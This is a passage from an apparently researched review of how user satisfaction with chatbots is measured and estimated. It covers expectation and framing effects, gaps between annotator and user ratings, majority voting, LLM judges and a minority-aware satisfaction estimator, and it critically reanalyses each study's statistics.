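The results for warmth were different. Warm metaphors raised expected warmth from 2.71 to 3.53, but the two groups' warmth ratings after use (3.50 and 3.64) did not differ significantly. People who had read a warm metaphor were still more willing to cooperate with the agent (4.23 versus 3.85), which Khadpe and colleagues count as partial support for assimilation.

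A second experiment, with 120 people, compared five metaphors that all suggested warmth but differed in competence. Average intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The researchers describe a steady decline, but only the differences between the toddler and these three were significant. The fifth metaphor, a "middle schooler", did not differ significantly from any of the others. This fits the idea that people react mainly to large gaps. The effect may also be specific to the word "toddler", which is an unusual label for a booking system.

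In the third experiment, 80 people read a description of the system without using it and said whether they would try it. Interest averaged 2.95 for the competent metaphors and 1.50 for the others. A product's description therefore affects both who uses it and how they rate it. A company that undersells its assistant may get high ratings from very few people.

### Six models, described truthfully or falsely

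In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with real language models. They randomly assigned 162 US crowd workers to one of six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4). A landing page gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, alongside other models from the same family. Fifty-four participants read about the model they were about to use, 54 about a better one (the oversold group) and 54 about a worse one (the undersold group).

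Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms from given letters. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on one questionnaire (1 to 5) and its intelligence on another (1 to 7).

| Average before use | Oversold | Described truthfully | Undersold | Oversold versus undersold, in standard deviations |
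|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 (p = 0.029) |
| Intelligence | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 (p = 0.0009) |

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling. The oversold group did not differ significantly from the group given a true description on either questionnaire. The methods section places the first questionnaires before the landing page. If that were the real order, the description could not have caused these gaps. But a gap as large as the one for intelligence would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the methods section more likely misstates the order.

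After the session, the undersold group raised its ratings, the oversold group lowered them, and the group given a true description lowered them slightly. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. Their evidence that it did not close is thin, because they report neither the groups' average ratings after use nor a significance test of the remaining gap. In the appendix, they test only the gap before use, and their plot of ratings after use combines all three groups.

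They do report that, with the real model held constant, ratings rose more the further the description had undersold the model. This cannot show whether a gap between the oversold and undersold groups remained after use, because the change is the second rating minus the first. A flattering description that raises the first rating makes the change smaller even if it has no effect on the second. The gap in perceived intelligence was 0.67 points before use. It could have shrunk to 0.3 (assimilation), vanished, or reversed to −0.3 (contrast), and in each case the oversold group's ratings would have fallen relative to the undersold group's.

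Even if the missing averages were available, they would need adjusting for the model participants actually used. The best model in a family can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold, so participants whose model was oversold used only the bottom and middle models, and those whose model was undersold used only the middle and top ones.

The description had less influence on what people produced. GPT-5 scored each final product against a rubric, and quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the real model (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the description, from undersold to truthful to oversold, was associated with a rise of 0.14 standard deviations (not significant, p = 0.276). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a moderate one. The real model made no clear difference to the pictures, since DALL-E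 3 drew all of them.

Morabito and colleagues then tested whether three factors predicted the change in each person's ratings, using a separate regression for each. The factors were the quality of the person's products, whether the model had met their expectations (rated after each task as "fell short", "met" or "exceeded"), and the change in their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could do the task with the chatbot. The coefficients are in standard deviations.

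| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the products | −0.01 (p = 0.938) | 0.11 (p = 0.180) |
| Expectations met | 0.47 (p < 0.001) | 0.50 (p < 0.001) |
| Change in self-efficacy | 0.47 (p < 0.001) | 0.36 (p < 0.001) |

The paper concludes that experience, rather than output, changes people's ratings. But the comparison favours experience, because someone who says that a model exceeded expectations and then rates it higher than before has given much the same opinion twice. They may say "exceeded" because they are pleased. Schiebler criticises this kind of question in consumer research because people cannot reliably recall, after using a product, what they expected beforehand.

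The quality scores, by contrast, came from an outside judge, GPT-5, and were noisy. On a sample of the products, its scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average of three human raters, who agreed with each other no better. If the judge's errors were unrelated to how users felt, that much noise could shrink a real correlation of 0.3 to about 0.1. The scores also covered only the product a person chose to submit. A user who needed twenty attempts to get one good acronym could receive a high score but have a low opinion of the model. The near-zero coefficients are therefore weak evidence that quality doesn't matter to users.

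### Whether the two experiments conflict

The two experiments appear to conflict. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, people who expected less gave higher ratings after use, whereas Morabito and colleagues say that people who expected more gave higher ratings after use. But without ratings after use for each group, the later experiment can't establish a conflict. Its firm results are that descriptions changed people's first impressions and that people then revised those impressions toward the model's real ability. Both results are compatible with contrast.

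If a gap did survive in the later experiment, several differences in design could explain it. A toddler is much further from a competent travel agent than GPT-3.5 is from GPT-5, and people may absorb a small difference but react against a large one. Success is also fairly clear in travel planning, where the user either gets suitable flights and a hotel or does not. It is harder to say how funny an acronym should be, which leaves the description more room to influence the verdict. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, because the effects of the description did not vary with how often participants used chatbots or how comfortable they were with them.

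The two experiments also asked different questions. Morabito and colleagues asked how intelligent the model was, and a description with benchmark scores is evidence of that, so someone who has done three tasks with the model can reasonably still give some weight to its reputation. Khadpe and colleagues asked whether using the system had been frustrating, which people know without reading a description. Rating a single reply is probably more like answering the question about frustration, but neither experiment collected such ratings.

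### Leaderboards and product ratings

The experiment by Morabito and colleagues doesn't support their further claim that the preference data behind public leaderboards "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself." Each participant rated one model after reading its supposed name. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these leaderboards, visitors usually compare two unnamed models' replies to the same prompt and learn the names only after voting. A visitor's general expectations of chatbots apply to both replies, so they cancel out of the comparison in the linear formula.

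A model's reputation can still affect votes on anonymous models if people recognise the model from its style. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity works only when users cannot infer the model from its output, but they did not measure how often users can.

Their argument applies better to ratings inside a product, where users normally know which assistant they are using and have often read what its developer promised. Suppose a company launches a new version with a large campaign and its average rating falls from 4.2 to 4.0. The new version may be worse, or it may be better but less impressive than the campaign led users to expect. Collecting more ratings doesn't help tell which, because nearly everyone who used the new version saw the campaign.

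### What an estimator can do about it

A satisfaction estimator has the same problem, because the transcript doesn't record what the user expected. Khadpe and colleagues compared the chat logs from their first experiment and found no significant differences between the groups in the kinds of words used. Yet usability ratings differed by 0.44 points between the low- and high-competence metaphors. If an estimator had to give one score to identical transcripts from these two groups, its best prediction would be about 3.8, which on average would be 0.22 too low for one group and 0.22 too high for the other.

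This error is small for an individual rating, because the competence of the metaphor explained only about 6% of the variance in usability after use. The error matters more when developers use the estimator to predict averages. An estimator trained on ratings from before a campaign will keep predicting as if users' expectations had not changed.

Users' messages sometimes hint at what they expected. On the acronym task in Morabito and colleagues' experiment, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages in quicker succession, while undersold participants built more on the model's suggestions. An estimator could learn to associate terse, repeated requests with high expectations. But people also write that way when the replies are bad, and the oversold participants had weaker models on average. The paper's comparison of the groups' messages doesn't separate the effect of high expectations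 from that of bad replies.

Morabito and colleagues propose hiding the model's identity as one remedy. Random assignment can serve the same purpose outside the laboratory, as it did in the Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational systems. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019) describes how users said "Let's chat" to their Alexa device, which connected them to one of eight systems at random. People who reached different systems therefore started with the same expectations on average. A developer can do the same by serving two versions under one name and assigning users at random.

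Hiding the model's name makes expectations equal on average but doesn't remove them. In Khadpe and colleagues' first experiment, participants who read no metaphor expected almost as high a usability (2.99) as those who read a metaphor suggesting competence. A developer who hides the name still doesn't know how Ben's expectations differ from Ana's. Hiding it is also impractical when people choose or pay for a particular model, which is when reputation is likely to matter most.

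The other remedy is to measure expectations and use them as an input to the estimator. Morabito and colleagues suggest a short questionnaire alongside the rating. It should come before the conversation because people recall their earlier expectations poorly. Regular users would need to answer it repeatedly, since expectations change with experience, according to Newcastle University's overview. The question might affect the later rating by prompting people to compare the conversation with what they expected. For this reason, Khadpe and colleagues avoided asking whether the agent had met expectations, although they did ask what people expected. Asking only a random half of users would show whether the question changes ratings.

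A lenient person may give high numbers both for what they expect and for what they get, which would look like assimilation even if expectations had no effect on satisfaction. Both experiments avoided this problem by varying the description at random, so that lenient people were equally common in every group.

To predict the rating Ben will give, the estimator should use his measured expectation. To compare two versions of an assistant, it should predict ratings for both at the same level of expectation. In both cases, the estimator has to learn from data whether high expectations raise ratings in that product (assimilation) or lower them (contrast). A developer who assumed contrast and added points to the ratings of users with high expectations would make the comparison worse if those users were assimilating.

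## When the person rating is not the user

An outside annotator who reads a transcript can't see what the user expected, what they already knew, or how they like answers laid out, unless the user wrote it down. Many estimators still learn from such annotators' ratings. How well these ratings substitute for the user's own depends on why the two differ.

Suppose Dana, an outside annotator, gives Ben's Lisbon plan a 5, while Ben gave it a 3.

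| Cause | Example | Typical sign | What narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Ben wrote that he lands on Saturday night. The plan starts on Saturday morning, and Dana missed it | Dana changes her score on a second reading | More annotators, clearer instructions |
| Scale use | Dana thinks as well of the plan as Ben does, but gives any usable plan a 5 | Dana and Ben rank replies alike but score them differently | Scale calibration |
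| Information or preferences that only Ben has | Ben has already seen half the sights, or dislikes timetables, and never wrote so | Annotators agree with each other but not with Ben | Asking Ben |

Users can also rate carelessly. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people's explicit ratings of chatbots correlated only weakly with the opinions they gave in interviews. An automated tool scored the interviews, so its errors may explain some of the mismatch. But if users' ratings contain noise, even a perfect annotator could not match them exactly.

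### Experts and callers

The early comparisons come from spoken systems that predate today's assistants. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) analyses 128 laboratory calls by 38 people to a bus information system. The callers rated 2,897 exchanges from 1 to 5. "Experts", who were advanced students of computer science and engineering, later listened to the recordings and rated the same exchanges from the caller's point of view. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, with a weighted kappa of 0.5. Ultes and colleagues recommend expert ratings in general, because they are cheaper and similar enough to the callers' ratings.

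The correlation probably overstates how well the experts' ratings matched the callers', since every call started at 5 on both scales. Another result in the paper suggests that the two groups used the scale differently. The researchers trained models on the experts' ratings and used them to predict the callers'. For the type of model that had worked best when trained on callers' own ratings, the correlation with callers' scores fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But average recall, the share of each score's exchanges that the model labelled correctly, averaged across the scores, fell from 0.50 to 0.34, where chance is 0.20. A difference in scale use would produce this pattern, because the model would learn from the experts which exchanges went better but not which number a caller would give. Ultes and colleagues instead attribute the contrast to the uneven distribution of scores.

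What annotators rate also matters. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, asked eight people to achieve 30 set goals with Alexa. The users rated each response by itself for half the goals, and the whole interaction up to that point for the other half. Three annotators then rated single responses under a new scheme, Response Quality, and three others rated the interaction so far under Interaction Quality, the scheme used for the expert ratings of the bus calls.

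| | Response Quality | Interaction Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Turns rated | 950 | 700 |
| Correlation between annotators | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of their average with users' ratings | 0.76 | 0.32 |

The users answered different questions in the two columns, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.32 doesn't isolate the effect of the annotation scheme. Users may also find a running score hard to give, and the researchers dropped turns where they were unsure of it.

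Disagreement among the annotators explains some of the gap. When three annotators' ratings correlate at only 0.20, their average has a reliability of about 0.43, and correcting for that raises the correlation of 0.32 to about 0.49. The annotators were confused partly because Alexa users jump between errands, such as playing music and cancelling an appointment. The annotators hardly agreed on where one errand ended and the next began (kappa 0.16), a problem that seldom comes up in calls about buses. With only eight users, one or two unusual people could also have moved either figure.

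The Response Quality annotators also had the advantage of hearing what the user said next, and they had instructions to consider complaints and rephrasings. The 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of how well annotators can judge a reply before the user reacts.

### Satisfaction as a fulfilled request

The User Satisfaction Simulation dataset (USS), for which Sun and colleagues had 40 annotators label 6,800 dialogues, defines its five scores in almost the same words as Response Quality:

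1. The system fails to understand and fulfil the request.
2. It understands the request but does not satisfy it in any way.
3. It satisfies the request partially, or explains how the user can get it fulfilled.
4. It satisfies the request, but gives more information than the user asked for or takes extra turns.
5. It satisfies the request completely and efficiently.

Bodigutla and colleagues called the top score "excellent", and in USS it became "very satisfied". But a user can be very satisfied with a response that doesn't meet the definition of that score. If the Lisbon plan includes a restaurant tip that Ana didn't ask for and loves, the correct label is 4. If Ben gets exactly what he requested in a tone he finds rude, the correct label is 5. Annotators who follow the instructions will all misjudge both users in the same way, so agreement between them doesn't rule out this error. The definitions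 do help, because they leave less room for the annotators' own tastes and cut-offs.

The USS dialogues come from five older collections, including customer-service chats from a Chinese online shop and English conversations about bookings and films. The researchers kept only conversations in which a classifier had detected anger, disgust, fear or sadness. When three annotators gave three different scores, a fourth rechecked the dialogue. USS has no ratings from the original users, so nobody can use it to test whether the annotators' labels match those users' satisfaction. The 0.76 from the Alexa study can't replace that test, because the USS annotators rated each turn without using the user's next message.

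Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, reduced the scale to two labels: dissatisfied if the system fails to understand or fulfil the request, and satisfied if it at least partially succeeds. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 on one part of the data and 0.86 on another, compared with 0.574 for the original five-point labels. These figures are only loosely comparable, because GPT-4 had written new replies meant to reverse the user's satisfaction, which probably made the cases clearer than those in ordinary logs. Abolghasemi argues that two labels make annotation less subjective. Using two labels also narrows the question further, to whether the system did any part of what the user asked.

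When instructions allow it, even outside readers consider more than this. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, had 70 crowd workers rate 200 dialogues in which one person recommends films to another. The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in overall ratings each aspect of the dialogue explained.

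| Aspect of the dialogue | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Task completion (the seeker accepts a recommendation) | 41% |
| Interest arousal (the recommender suggests an unfamiliar film and makes the seeker curious) | 37% |
| Understanding of the seeker's request | 35% |
| Efficiency (a suitable film within three exchanges) | 16% |
| All four together | 56% |
| All four plus the ratings of single replies | 61% |

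For single replies, relevance explained 38% of the variance in satisfaction and interestingness 9%. Siro and colleagues name interest arousal as the most important aspect of a whole dialogue, but task completion was slightly more important in their regression, so the two are best treated as equal. The USS definitions don't include interest arousal. They do include efficiency, but it mattered least to these workers, who were satisfied with 61.5% of the dialogues they called inefficient.

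These percentages describe the workers' impressions, not those of the people who wanted a film. They also result partly from the instructions, which told workers to base the overall rating on their aspect ratings. The halo effect that Müller and colleagues found would raise them further.

USS contains 1,000 dialogues from the same film collection, so comparing the two sets of ratings gives a rough idea of how much the definitions matter. Only 13% of the USS ratings for these dialogues are above 3, while Siro and colleagues' workers rated 62% of replies above 3. The two groups read different selections, and the USS selection favoured unhappy conversations. But a reply such as "What kind of films do you like?" fulfils no request yet, so the USS definitions make a 4 less likely even if the seeker is enjoying the conversation.

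### Thirty-three large gaps

When researchers set users' goals, the users have few private purposes for an annotator to miss. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. Over 45 days, 51 people in China asked their own questions, and 25 others acted as an AI system and searched the web for answers. The users graded each turn and each whole dialogue from 0 to 4. Nine annotators, in groups of three, then graded dialogues as if they had been the user.

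When all three annotators gave a dialogue the same grade, the user had given that grade in 62% of cases. The figure rises to 91% if 3 ("satisfied") and 4 ("highly satisfied") count as one grade. Most of the mismatches were therefore between 3 and 4, which looks more like a difference in how people use the scale than in how they saw the conversation.

The researchers examined 33 dialogues in which the user and the annotators were at least two grades apart, with the help of the users' suggestions for improvement and the annotators' notes. The user gave the lower grade in 29 of them. Eight of these users gave no reason. Among the other 21, eight found the answers too short and three found them too long, but the right length is hard to judge without knowing how much the person wanted to read. Two complained of slow replies, which a reader can't detect from the wording of a transcript.

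Other users complained about faults that an attentive annotator might have caught. Two received answers that barely addressed the question, and one received outdated information. The rest objected to one-sided answers (two users), an aggressive tone, poor organisation or the lack of a clarifying question (one each). In one of the four dialogues where the annotators gave the lower grade, the user and the annotators plainly used the scale differently, since the user had noticed the same faults but still gave a high grade.

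The imbalance of 29 to 4 suggests that annotators overlook dissatisfaction far more often than they imagine it. Part of the imbalance may be statistical, because a grade merged from three people is less often extreme than one person's grade. Either way, an estimator trained on such labels will miss some of the conversations its developers most want to find.

### Majority vote and its alternative

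When annotators disagree, developers often keep the score that most of them gave and treat the minority's score as an error. This works well if the question has one right answer, such as whether the assistant booked the right dates, and annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and larger panels do better still. Sun and colleagues also treated disagreement as error when they removed annotators whose ratings were inconsistent with the others'.

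Now suppose everyone reads the Lisbon plan carefully, but 30% of people are dissatisfied with it because they dislike timetables. If the annotators have the same mix of tastes, a majority of a three-person panel will label the plan "satisfied" 78% of the time, and a majority of a 21-person panel will do so 97% of the time. Adding annotators makes the label more certain, but 30% of users are still dissatisfied. The developer needs to know about this disagreement, so the estimator should learn to predict "70% satisfied" rather than "satisfied". Engelbrecht and colleagues' model, which predicts a distribution of ratings, is an early example of this approach.

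Chu and colleagues' results partly support each side. Majority votes usually matched the grade that the annotators settled on after discussion, so voting is a good way to find out what a panel would conclude without the effort of a discussion. Votes predicted the user's rating less well. When grades were grouped into satisfied (3 or 4) and dissatisfied (0 to 2), users agreed with a unanimous panel in 91% of dialogues but with the majority of a split panel in only 64%.

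Majority voting is reasonable if a dataset must have one label per dialogue, since users sided with the majority almost twice as often as with the minority. The researchers conclude that it may not suit conversational search, and it does lose information, because a two-to-one vote gets the same label as a unanimous one despite being much weaker evidence. Storing the individual votes preserves this difference and requires no extra annotation.

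Discussion can make annotators agree with each other without bringing them closer to the user. Chu and colleagues asked annotators to reconsider dialogues they had disagreed about, first alone, then after seeing each other's grades, and finally in a meeting. With grades 3 and 4 merged, their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.33 after the first step, 0.48 after the second and 0.99 after the third. The share of dialogues in which their median grade matched the user's barely changed, from 62% to 63%. (Both figures are probably low because they cover only contested dialogues.) The annotators were also no better at telling which of two dialogues the same user had rated higher, a comparison that isn't affected by how strict the user is. They were right for 71% of pairs both before and after the discussions.

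In the discussions, a lone rater who gave a low grade persuaded the others more often than one who gave a high grade. Chu and colleagues suggest that the low scorer had noticed something unsatisfying in the dialogue. Where the gaps in ratings were largest, users were almost always the less satisfied party, so a single low score is a good reason to reread the conversation before outvoting the rater who gave it.

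To tell whether annotators disagree because of noise or stable differences, developers can ask them to rate some conversations again after a few weeks. If annotators disagree with their own earlier scores about as often as with each other, the disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging or voting is appropriate. If they repeat their own scores, the differences are stable, and a severity model can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from some annotators being stricter than others.

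### LLM judges and users' own ratings

The best LLM judge in the tests by Bodhwani and colleagues correlated at 0.85 with an outside panel's ratings. Results were much weaker in studies from 2025 and 2026 that used people's ratings of their own conversations.

Wang and colleagues' judges that had no information about the user reached at most 0.21. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025), most of the judge's scores correlated below 0.11 with the satisfaction of people interviewed by an AI. But that judge scored things like question quality and conversation flow, so the result doesn't show how well it would have predicted satisfaction if asked to.

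*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' scores for 1,636 recorded conversations between human strangers with how successful the participants said the conversations had been. The best correlation was 0.32. The best judge picked the better conversation 94% of the time when one came from the 91 most successful and the other from the 35 least successful, but choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, the best judge was right 66% of the time, compared with 61% for choosing the longer transcript. The judges could recognise conversations that had gone very well or very badly, but most conversations were in between.

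*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing what judges are missing. The study interviewed 21 computer science researchers who used a tool that infers a person's interests from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor a literature report and then writes it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the results. Four LLM judges received the same material, along with definitions of each possible fault and six examples, and had to predict whether the person had liked a result. None did significantly better than always answering "liked".

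Only the user could know some of the reasons. Participants rejected suggestions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out, or objected to statements about their work that were accurate but unimportant to them. However, the test was hard. It had two liked results for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" was right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also chose one of the two liked results to resemble the disliked one in style. A judge's answers could be no more accurate than always answering "liked" and still contain some information about what people disliked.

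Agreement with annotators doesn't show how well a judge predicts what the user prefers. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators chose which dialogue in each of 175 pairs the user would find more satisfying, or called a tie. They agreed with each other in 47% of cases, while LLM judges agreed with the annotators in 59% of ratings. The judges and annotators disagreed partly because annotators called ties more often, in 22% of ratings compared with 0.6% and 7.4% for the two judges. But the comparison didn't include any user's own choice, so both the annotators and the judges could have been wrong about what the user preferred.

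The drop from 0.85 to about 0.2 or 0.3 may not be entirely due to things that only users know. Bodhwani and colleagues tested frontier models, while Wang and colleagues and Züfle and colleagues used much smaller ones. A panel's average also contains less noise than one user's score. Most of the ratings that Wang and colleagues collected are 4 or 5, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations. How developers use the judge model also matters. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a language model asked directly for overall satisfaction predicted human judges' ratings worse than a constant guess, but combining its answers to narrower questions and fitting them to each human judge roughly halved the constant guess's error. A cleaner test would give one strong judge model transcripts rated by both the original users and a panel, then compare how accurately it predicts the ratings of a single panel member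 and those of the user.

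## Groups of users whose ratings the average hides

Training an estimator on users' own ratings avoids the gap between annotators and users, but differences among users cause another problem. An estimator that gives a reply the same score for everyone mostly reproduces the most common pattern of ratings, because most of the data follows that pattern.

Suppose 80% of users rate a detailed travel plan 5 and a short one 3. The other 20% rate the detailed plan 3. They may prefer short plans, or they may share the majority's taste but rate everything two points lower.

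| | Detailed plan | Short plan |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 5 | 3 |
| Minority, if they prefer short plans | 3 | 5 |
| Best single prediction in that case | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Minority, if they are strict | 3 | 1 |
| Best single prediction in that case | 4.6 | 2.6 |

In both cases the predictions are off by 0.4 points for the majority and 1.6 points for the minority, so the RMSE is 0.8. If the minority is strict, the estimator still ranks the two plans correctly for everyone, and scale calibration can correct the scores. But if the minority prefers short plans, a developer who follows the estimator will give detailed plans to everyone, including the 20% who like them less. Lowering that group's predictions by a constant wouldn't help, because the detailed plan would still rank higher.

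Developers can group users by demographics, by what they prefer or by how they score. They often know someone's age or country before that person has rated anything, but demographic groups are of little use if tastes vary as much within them as between them. An estimator needs groups based on preference to rank replies, but finding these groups takes ratings of replies that differ in the qualities users disagree about. Groups based on scoring are the easiest to compute, but a low-scoring group mixes strict raters with people the assistant served badly.

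### An estimator for majority and minority users

Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build an estimator that works for both a majority and a minority of users. They used ESConv, a dataset that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. It contains 1,300 conversations about personal problems, in which the supporters were trained crowd workers, not an AI. After every two messages from the supporter, the person seeking help rated how helpful those messages were, from 1 to 5 stars. The dataset leans towards satisfied users because its creators filtered out weak conversations, partly using the seekers' ratings.

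Fu and colleagues count star ratings of 3 or lower as low satisfaction. They treat each conversation as a separate user and assign it to the majority group if more than 60% of its ratings are high. This puts 81.4% of conversations in the majority and 18.6% in the minority.

Fu and colleagues first gave GPT-4.1-mini part of a conversation and the seeker's actual score. The model wrote what the seeker wanted, which strategy the supporter used, whether the strategy suited the seeker, and why the seeker gave that score. In one conversation, a seeker described how drinking had harmed their sleep while they had a job. The supporter asked whether they had lost the job because of it, and the seeker gave a 2. GPT-4.1-mini wrote that the question had turned to the job loss instead of the seeker's feelings. Fu and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to produce both the explanation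 and the score from the conversation alone.

These explanations are guesses made with the answer already known. GPT-4.1-mini identified the supporter's strategy correctly in only 63% of the training cases. The prompt includes the seeker's type of problem and emotion but not their earlier ratings, so the "user-specific" reasoning can use only what the conversation reveals.

Fu and colleagues next cluster users by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting a model for each group. They start with two copies of the trained model, one for the majority and one for the minority. They assign each user to the copy with the lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. (A model that gives every word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.) They then train each copy further on the users assigned to it, and repeat both steps.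 In practice, they move users in batches, starting with 20 from the majority and 20 from the minority.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The estimator writes an explanation and a score, and receives a reward of +1 if the score is exactly right and −1 if it isn't. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also subtracts a penalty when the estimator's word probabilities drift away from those of a reference model:

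total reward = reward for the score − 0.2 · KL(estimator, reference model)

KL divergence measures how much two models' probabilities differ. Ordinary PPO has one reference model, usually the one from the first round of training. Fu and colleagues expect that model to favour majority behaviour. Their version still produces a single estimator, but it uses either the majority copy or the minority copy as the reference, whichever has the lower perplexity on the input.

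On the validation conversations, clustering raised F1 for low satisfaction from 0.24 to 0.60 and F1 for high satisfaction from 0.85 to 0.92. F1 for low satisfaction rose from 0.29 to 0.80 in the minority but fell from 0.21 to 0.08 in the majority. The final method gained much less:

| F1 for low satisfaction | First training only | With ordinary PPO | With a reference model per group |
|---|---|---|---|
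| Plain prompt | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Prompt that asks for reasoning | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Same prompt, trained on the explanations | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The largest gain, from 0.22 to 0.36, arose partly because ordinary PPO had made that model worse. The model trained on explanations showed no gain over ordinary PPO, which Fu and colleagues attribute to errors in the explanations. They used one random seed and about 130 test conversations, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

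All of these scores are low. About 18.5% of the ratings in the whole dataset are low, so a rule that labelled every turn "low" would have an F1 of about 0.31. Six of the nine scores are below that. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on high ratings, while the rule would never recognise a satisfied user.

### What a constant answer would score

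Fu and colleagues define the minority by its low ratings, so anyone who knows who belongs to it can easily predict those ratings. In the whole dataset, 782 of the minority's 1,238 ratings (63%) are low. Always answering "low" for this group gives a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.77. After clustering, the three versions of the model had F1 scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.80. For the version that scored 0.80, the published averages imply that about 70% of the group's validation ratings were low, in which case always answering "low" would score about 0.82.

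The same trick works when all users are pooled. The rule in the second row below predicts "low" for every user in the minority and "high" for every user in the majority, without using the conversations.

| | F1, low | F1, high | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clustering result (validation data) | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Constant answer for each group (whole dataset) | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

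The clustered models did more than repeat one answer. The best had an F1 of 0.46 for the minority's high ratings, where the constant answer would score zero. But knowing a user's group is enough to match the main result, and the group label comes from the ratings the estimator is supposed to predict.

So it matters whether the text used to assign users to groups included their ratings. Fu and colleagues compute perplexity over each user's "dialogue set" and train the two copies on the same set. That set probably includes scores, since their diagram of this step shows pairs of explanations and scores, and the copies could hardly learn to predict scores without them. If the validation text also included scores, a conversation full of 3s would go to the minority copy because that copy assigns 3s a higher probability. The copy would then be predicting the same ratings that had caused the conversation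 to be assigned to it.

The researchers don't report removing the scores before assigning the validation conversations to groups. Assignment could partly work without the scores, since a whole conversation includes the seeker's later reactions. However, the final estimator, which has to predict without being told the group, never scored above 0.36, as one would expect if the assignment supplied most of the gain. The code is public, so rerunning the clustering without scores or explanations would settle the question.

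Fu and colleagues also call the clustering unsupervised, meaning it needs no group labels. But they drew the starting batches from groups they had defined by ratings, and the two copies were identical at first, so only this starting split could make them diverge. In the best run, the split went from 20 minority and 20 majority batches to 17 and 23 after two rounds.

### Strict raters or different tastes

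As evidence that the two groups have different preferences, Fu and colleagues compare each group's ratings of emotional support strategies, such as reassurance and reflecting the seeker's feelings, with its ratings of cognitive ones, such as questions, suggestions and information. In the majority group, 94% of ratings for emotional strategies were high, compared with 91% for cognitive ones. In the minority group, the figures were 44% and 33%.

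Both groups rated emotional strategies more highly than cognitive ones. The gap looks larger in the minority mainly because the majority's ratings are close to the ceiling. The odds of a high rating were 1.5 times as great for emotional strategies as for cognitive ones in the majority, and 1.6 times as great in the minority. The Rasch model predicts roughly this pattern for two groups with the same taste but different severity, because severity lowers the log odds of a high rating by the same amount for every reply.

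The individual scores also suggest a difference in scale use. About 80% of the minority's low ratings are 3s. Someone who gives a 3 to every adequate message would land in the minority without being unhappy. A lenient person who happened to get a poor supporter would also land there, because the researchers treat each conversation as a separate user. The minority may include some people with unusual tastes, but the comparison of strategies doesn't reveal them. Better evidence of different tastes would be a kind of reply that one group rates above the alternatives and another rates below them.

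### Age, ethnicity and politics

Comparing two replies directly avoids most of the problem with severity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used this design in HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 people in the US and the UK. The researchers work at Prolific, which recruits participants for studies. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or called a tie.

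The analysis estimates how likely each model is to win from

advantage of A over B = (skill of A − skill of B) + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B) / √3

The group adjustment is the sum of three terms, for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The model estimates all three together so that it doesn't attribute a preference of young people to a party that many of them support. It also uses partial pooling, which pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the data support a difference.

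Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people also rated more comparisons as ties (12.5% versus 9.7%).

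Ranks can make these differences look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in the votes could move one of them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, also ranked first among older participants in both countries.

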